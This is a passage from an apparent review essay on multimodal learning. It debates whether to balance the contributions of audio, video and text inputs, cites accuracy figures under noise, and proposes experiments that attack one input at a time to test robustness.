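The method also compresses each input's features to remove irrelevant detail. Xu and colleagues intend to compress low-contribution inputs more, but their printed formulas would do the opposite, because they put less weight on preserving information from high-contribution inputs.

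The most direct support for the case against balancing is a comparison on AVE that changed only the gradient rule. Favouring the high-contribution input gave 74.21% accuracy, OGM 72.45%, no adjustment 72.18%, and favouring the low-contribution input 70.95%. These differences are small. If a tenth of AVE's clips were held out for testing, two points would be about eight clips.

In the noise tests, the method was slightly less accurate than an earlier noise-tolerant method on clean MVSA data (78.32% against 79.15%). It was more accurate under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise (69.75% against 61.04%) and the strongest Gaussian noise (63.74% against 62.04%). When the training data contained the same noise, its accuracy rose to 76.62% and 77.99%, respectively. Training on the same noise used in the test evidently helps a great deal, but training on random noise does not expose a model to adversarial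 attacks.

The three methods thus have quite different evidence behind them:

| Method | Random noise | Missing or single inputs | Worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Negative Learning | Yes | Blanked text | No |
| IIBalance | No | Accuracy of each input alone | No |
| Contribution-guided asymmetric learning | Yes | Accuracy of each input alone, on AVE | No |

### The reply: a fallback has to be trained

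Those who favour balancing can answer that an input may look uninformative only because joint training left its encoder undertrained. *BalanceBenchmark* found that on CREMA-D both encoders performed worse after joint training than after training alone, and that the drop was larger for video. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) therefore intervenes early in training, slowing the encoder that has acquired more information so that the other can learn more while it still can.

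IIBalance's own results support this reply. Its video branch reached 80.55% on CREMA-D, compared with 38.58% after ordinary joint training. Even training on an input alone may not show how much information it contains, since the video-only network in *PDMP* scored 62.17% on the same dataset with a different encoder and a single frame per clip. Budgets based on single inputs also leave out information that appears only when inputs are combined. *MSCR* (2026) aims to capture this information while still balancing the use of the inputs.

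An undertrained encoder matters more under attack. Suppose audio has a margin of 4 and an attack can lower it by 6, while video has a margin of 2 and an attack can lower it by 3. If w is audio's weight and 1 − w is video's, the model withstands an attack on audio when w is below 0.5 and an attack on video when w is above 0.2, so any weight between 0.2 and 0.5 protects against either attack. If joint training leaves video with a margin of only 0.5, withstanding the audio attack requires w below 0.2 and withstanding the video attack requires w above 0.38, so no weight protects against both.

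The example supports training the weak encoder properly, but it gives no specific reason to make the contributions equal. They are equal at w = 0.33, which is only one of many safe weights. Training and weighting are separate choices, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) makes the related criticism that balancing methods improve the encoders but don't correct the model's bias towards one input during prediction.

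### Measurements that would decide

A fair test would therefore vary how the encoders are trained and how their inputs are weighted separately. It would train one set of encoders with ordinary joint training and another with a separate loss for each input, then combine each set both with equal contributions and with contributions matched to each input's accuracy. All four models would be tested with PGD attacks on one input at a time, using the same budgets for every model. If matched contributions gave the higher worst single-source accuracy with well-trained encoders, the critics of balancing would be right about robustness as well as clean accuracy. If encoder training mattered much more than the weights, the reply would be right about what a model needs under attack.

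The datasets should include some where the more informative input is easier to attack, as audio was for Yang and colleagues on Kinetics-Sounds, and some where it is harder. Otherwise the result could depend on which input was more vulnerable. For IIBalance, the attack should also target the weights it gives each input, for instance by raising the confidence of predictions from the attacked input.

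A test that needs less compute would be to freeze the encoders of a model that averages its inputs' scores, vary the weight given to each input, and attack each input at every setting. *PDMP* already plots clean accuracy against the inputs' relative contributions on CREMA-D and AVE. Adding worst single-source accuracy to such a plot would show whether the best ratio for clean data is close to the best ratio under attack.
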